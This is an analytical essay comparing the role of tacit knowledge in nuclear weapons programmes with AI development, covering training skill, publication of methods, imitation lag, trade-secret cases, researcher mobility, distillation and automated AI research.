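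The evidence, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist John Manley planned a bomb laboratory for 43 people, because he and his colleagues thought the design would be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

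By the 1980s computers did most of the calculations, but American nuclear weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs left out important physics. The designers considered a prediction good if it came within 25 per cent of the actual explosive yield. A new designer needed five to ten years of training. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed.

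Other countries found the atomic bomb hard to copy. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although its team included Los Alamos veterans. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

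The main objection is that all these countries succeeded. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive without stopping it. The length of the delay is uncertain, because most of these countries also had to spend time producing their own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, and accepted in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

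Manufacturers also gradually build skills into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains people to use it.

There is some direct evidence of forgetting. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in warheads, in the early 1990s. It decided to resume production in 2000 but succeeded only in 2008. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that most of the original staff had gone by 2000. Government auditors said that the responsible agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The agency denied this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. Good records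 help preserve knowledge, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses detailed documents from a closed factory that made the plutonium cores of bombs.

### Tacit knowledge in AI training

Large training runs have also depended on practical skill. In 2022 Meta published a logbook kept while it trained OPT-175B, a language model, on about a thousand chips. Over two months its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, because machines broke down or the model's error suddenly rose. They often had to guess which setting to change.

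Some of that skill is now built into software. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Programs handled all but three without significant help from engineers. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published a change to the training algorithm that prevents some of the sudden rises in error, and reported no such rises while training its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

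AI researchers need judgement to predict which methods that work in small experiments will also work in large ones. Bomb designers had a similar problem with their computer models, but they could check a prediction only with a rare and very expensive nuclear test. An AI researcher can run a small experiment overnight. Software can also be copied exactly, whereas two explosive castings made from the same instructions can differ. Tacit knowledge therefore probably slows newcomers to AI less than it slowed newcomers to nuclear weapons.

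AI skills are also unlikely to decay soon. People forget a craft when they stop practising it, but more people learn to train models every year. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. Even if everyone forgot how to train a large model, the existing weights would still work, whereas a neglected warhead corrodes and its radioactive parts decay.

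### Published methods

Koonin counts three ideas among the openly published essentials for building AI: the transformer, the scaling laws, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers had published all three by 2020, and no government can withdraw them.

Leading American laboratories have disclosed less since then. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the size, the training compute and the method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The average score in a Stanford-led index of AI companies' openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies.

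Some Chinese laboratories publish much more about their methods. DeepSeek's report on V3 explains how the company trained the model with less precise numbers to save computation. In February 2025, DeepSeek released some of the software that moves data between its chips. Its paper on the reasoning model R1 describes two approaches that failed, which can save other researchers months of work.

But DeepSeek doesn't release its training data, so outsiders cannot repeat its work exactly. This is a large omission if Patel and Han are right that better data has contributed more than better model design. Koonin is right about the basic principles, but a team that knew only the open literature would still have much to work out for itself. The company that discovers the next important method will decide whether to make it public, and governments can influence that decision.

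### How long a secret lasts

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model reasoned at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, but kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on the method, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 44.6 per cent for o1-preview and 79.2 per cent for the full o1, released in December.

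To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write several solutions to each problem. A program checked the final answers and rewarded solutions that did better than the group's average. DeepSeek had already published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1 do not measure how long it would take to build such a model from nothing.

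OpenAI's announcement may have helped simply by showing that the approach worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe something similar in 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima helped turn a modest Soviet research effort into an all-out programme. Once DeepSeek published its method, others needed much less time. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing.

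In 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 128 days after Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model it roughly matched. That is almost the same delay as for DeepSeek's R1, but the two cases measure different things, because DeepSeek reproduced a particular technique while Z.ai matched a general level of performance. Both are also strong companies with thousands of chips. Most developers have never matched either American model, so the typical delay must be much longer.

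### Trade secrets and staff

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes at least 14 per cent of the differences in performance among 809 models to their developers' own methods. It estimates that Microsoft used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimate also counts better data and help from other models, which helps explain Microsoft's high figure, because Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same developer, so a company with good private methods does not get the same benefit every time.

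American prosecutors have used criminal law to protect knowledge of how to build AI. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. He began copying in May 2022, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024, by which time he could already have passed the files on. The conviction may deter others, but there is no good measure of how many.

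What employees remember is harder to protect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. California also does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Such agreements can be valid in Britain, where Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind made some staff wait up to a year before joining a competitor, which is long enough for many secrets to go out of date.

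Experienced people can transfer know-how quickly. Two researchers who had worked on Meta's LLaMA and one from Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. Five months later it released a model with 7 billion weights that, in the company's own tests, beat a Meta model nearly twice as large.

China has tried to keep its AI experts in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred the founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta was buying, from leaving the country. These measures make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese experts, but they don't affect what DeepSeek publishes. How much know-how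 they have kept in China is unknown.

The nuclear record suggests that governments may also be monitoring the wrong people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to keep Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that the feared exodus did not happen. Countries that wanted nuclear weapons usually sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. The United States and Russia concentrated on experts who might leave Russia and did little to check who was coming there to train.

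Even strict limits on training researchers abroad might not have stopped DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 of the company's researchers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

Barnett is more hopeful about tracking people, because he thinks relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. Nuclear weapons design offers some support for this, since the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. But R1 and GLM-5.2 suggest that following a leader takes less skill than leading. New people can also learn. Experienced AI researchers are probably scarce partly because few companies own enough chips for a very large training run. As more companies build large clusters, more people will get experience with such runs.

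### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer gain capabilities without hiring anyone or obtaining another company's weights. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to train an open model with 32 billion weights. That model solved 72.6 per cent of a set of olympiad problems, compared with 47 per cent for one that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning.

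A small set of examples can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. In 2025 a Stanford-led team fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The base model had already learned most of the mathematics during pre-training, so the examples mainly taught it to reason at greater length.

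OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but did not publish that evidence. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check these claims without the logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

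DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total 150 million tokens if each contained 1,000. V4-Pro's pre-training used about 220,000 times as many tokens, so Claude's answers could not have replaced that training. But 150,000 exchanges are enough to teach a model useful skills, and are almost a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own distillation. Even if the accusations are true, they do not show how much the Chinese models gained.

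DeepSeek wrote in the journal Nature that it did not deliberately train R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many of them. This kind of distillation is almost impossible to prevent, because people post what chatbots write all over the internet.

The usual defence of distillation is that everyone does it. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions, as Anthropic acknowledges, and university researchers often distil other companies' models. OpenAI lets customers own the answers they receive, although its terms forbid using them to develop competing models. AI companies also trained on millions of people's writing without asking, which makes their complaints less sympathetic. This defence works well for the technique but poorly for the use of fake accounts, because a company that creates thousands of them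 to get around a ban knows it does not have permission.

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive by hiding a model's reasoning, verifying customers and blocking suspicious patterns of questions. IFP recommends that several American agencies help them do this. But a company can fully prevent distillation only by keeping the model for its own use, because customers have to be able to read the answers they buy.

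### AI systems that do AI research

Some of the most valuable models for internal use may be those that help build their successors. A company cannot duplicate an experienced researcher, and training a new one takes years. If a model could do the same work, its weights would contain much of the researcher's skill, and anyone who had the weights could copy that skill in a few hours. The skill would also survive decades without use.

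Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire one form of it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) holds that some tacit knowledge exists only in communities. Models may help people write down more of what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a model can study experts' decisions, describe the knowledge behind them and help pass it on to novices.

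Automation of AI research appears to be advancing quickly, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people supervising. These percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Neither company's figures have been independently audited.

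IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But IFP also notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI progress. More automation inside AI companies does not necessarily speed up progress, since researchers may still have to wait for chips or better data.

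Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors rejected both results. A second test of one question with an OpenAI model ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the test suggests that the agents were better at writing and running experiments than at producing convincing research.

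At Los Alamos, the physicists had the main ideas early and needed thousands of people for the engineering. AI agents can already do much of the engineering needed to build AI, so the human skill that remains scarce is choosing what to test and recognising a good result. If models learn to do that too, restrictions on researchers' travel and employment will matter much less than the security of the weights. A thief who stole such a model would still need chips, but a thousand copies of a model about the size of V4-Pro could run on 160 H200s, which together rent for about $740 an hour. The copies' experiments would need more chips.
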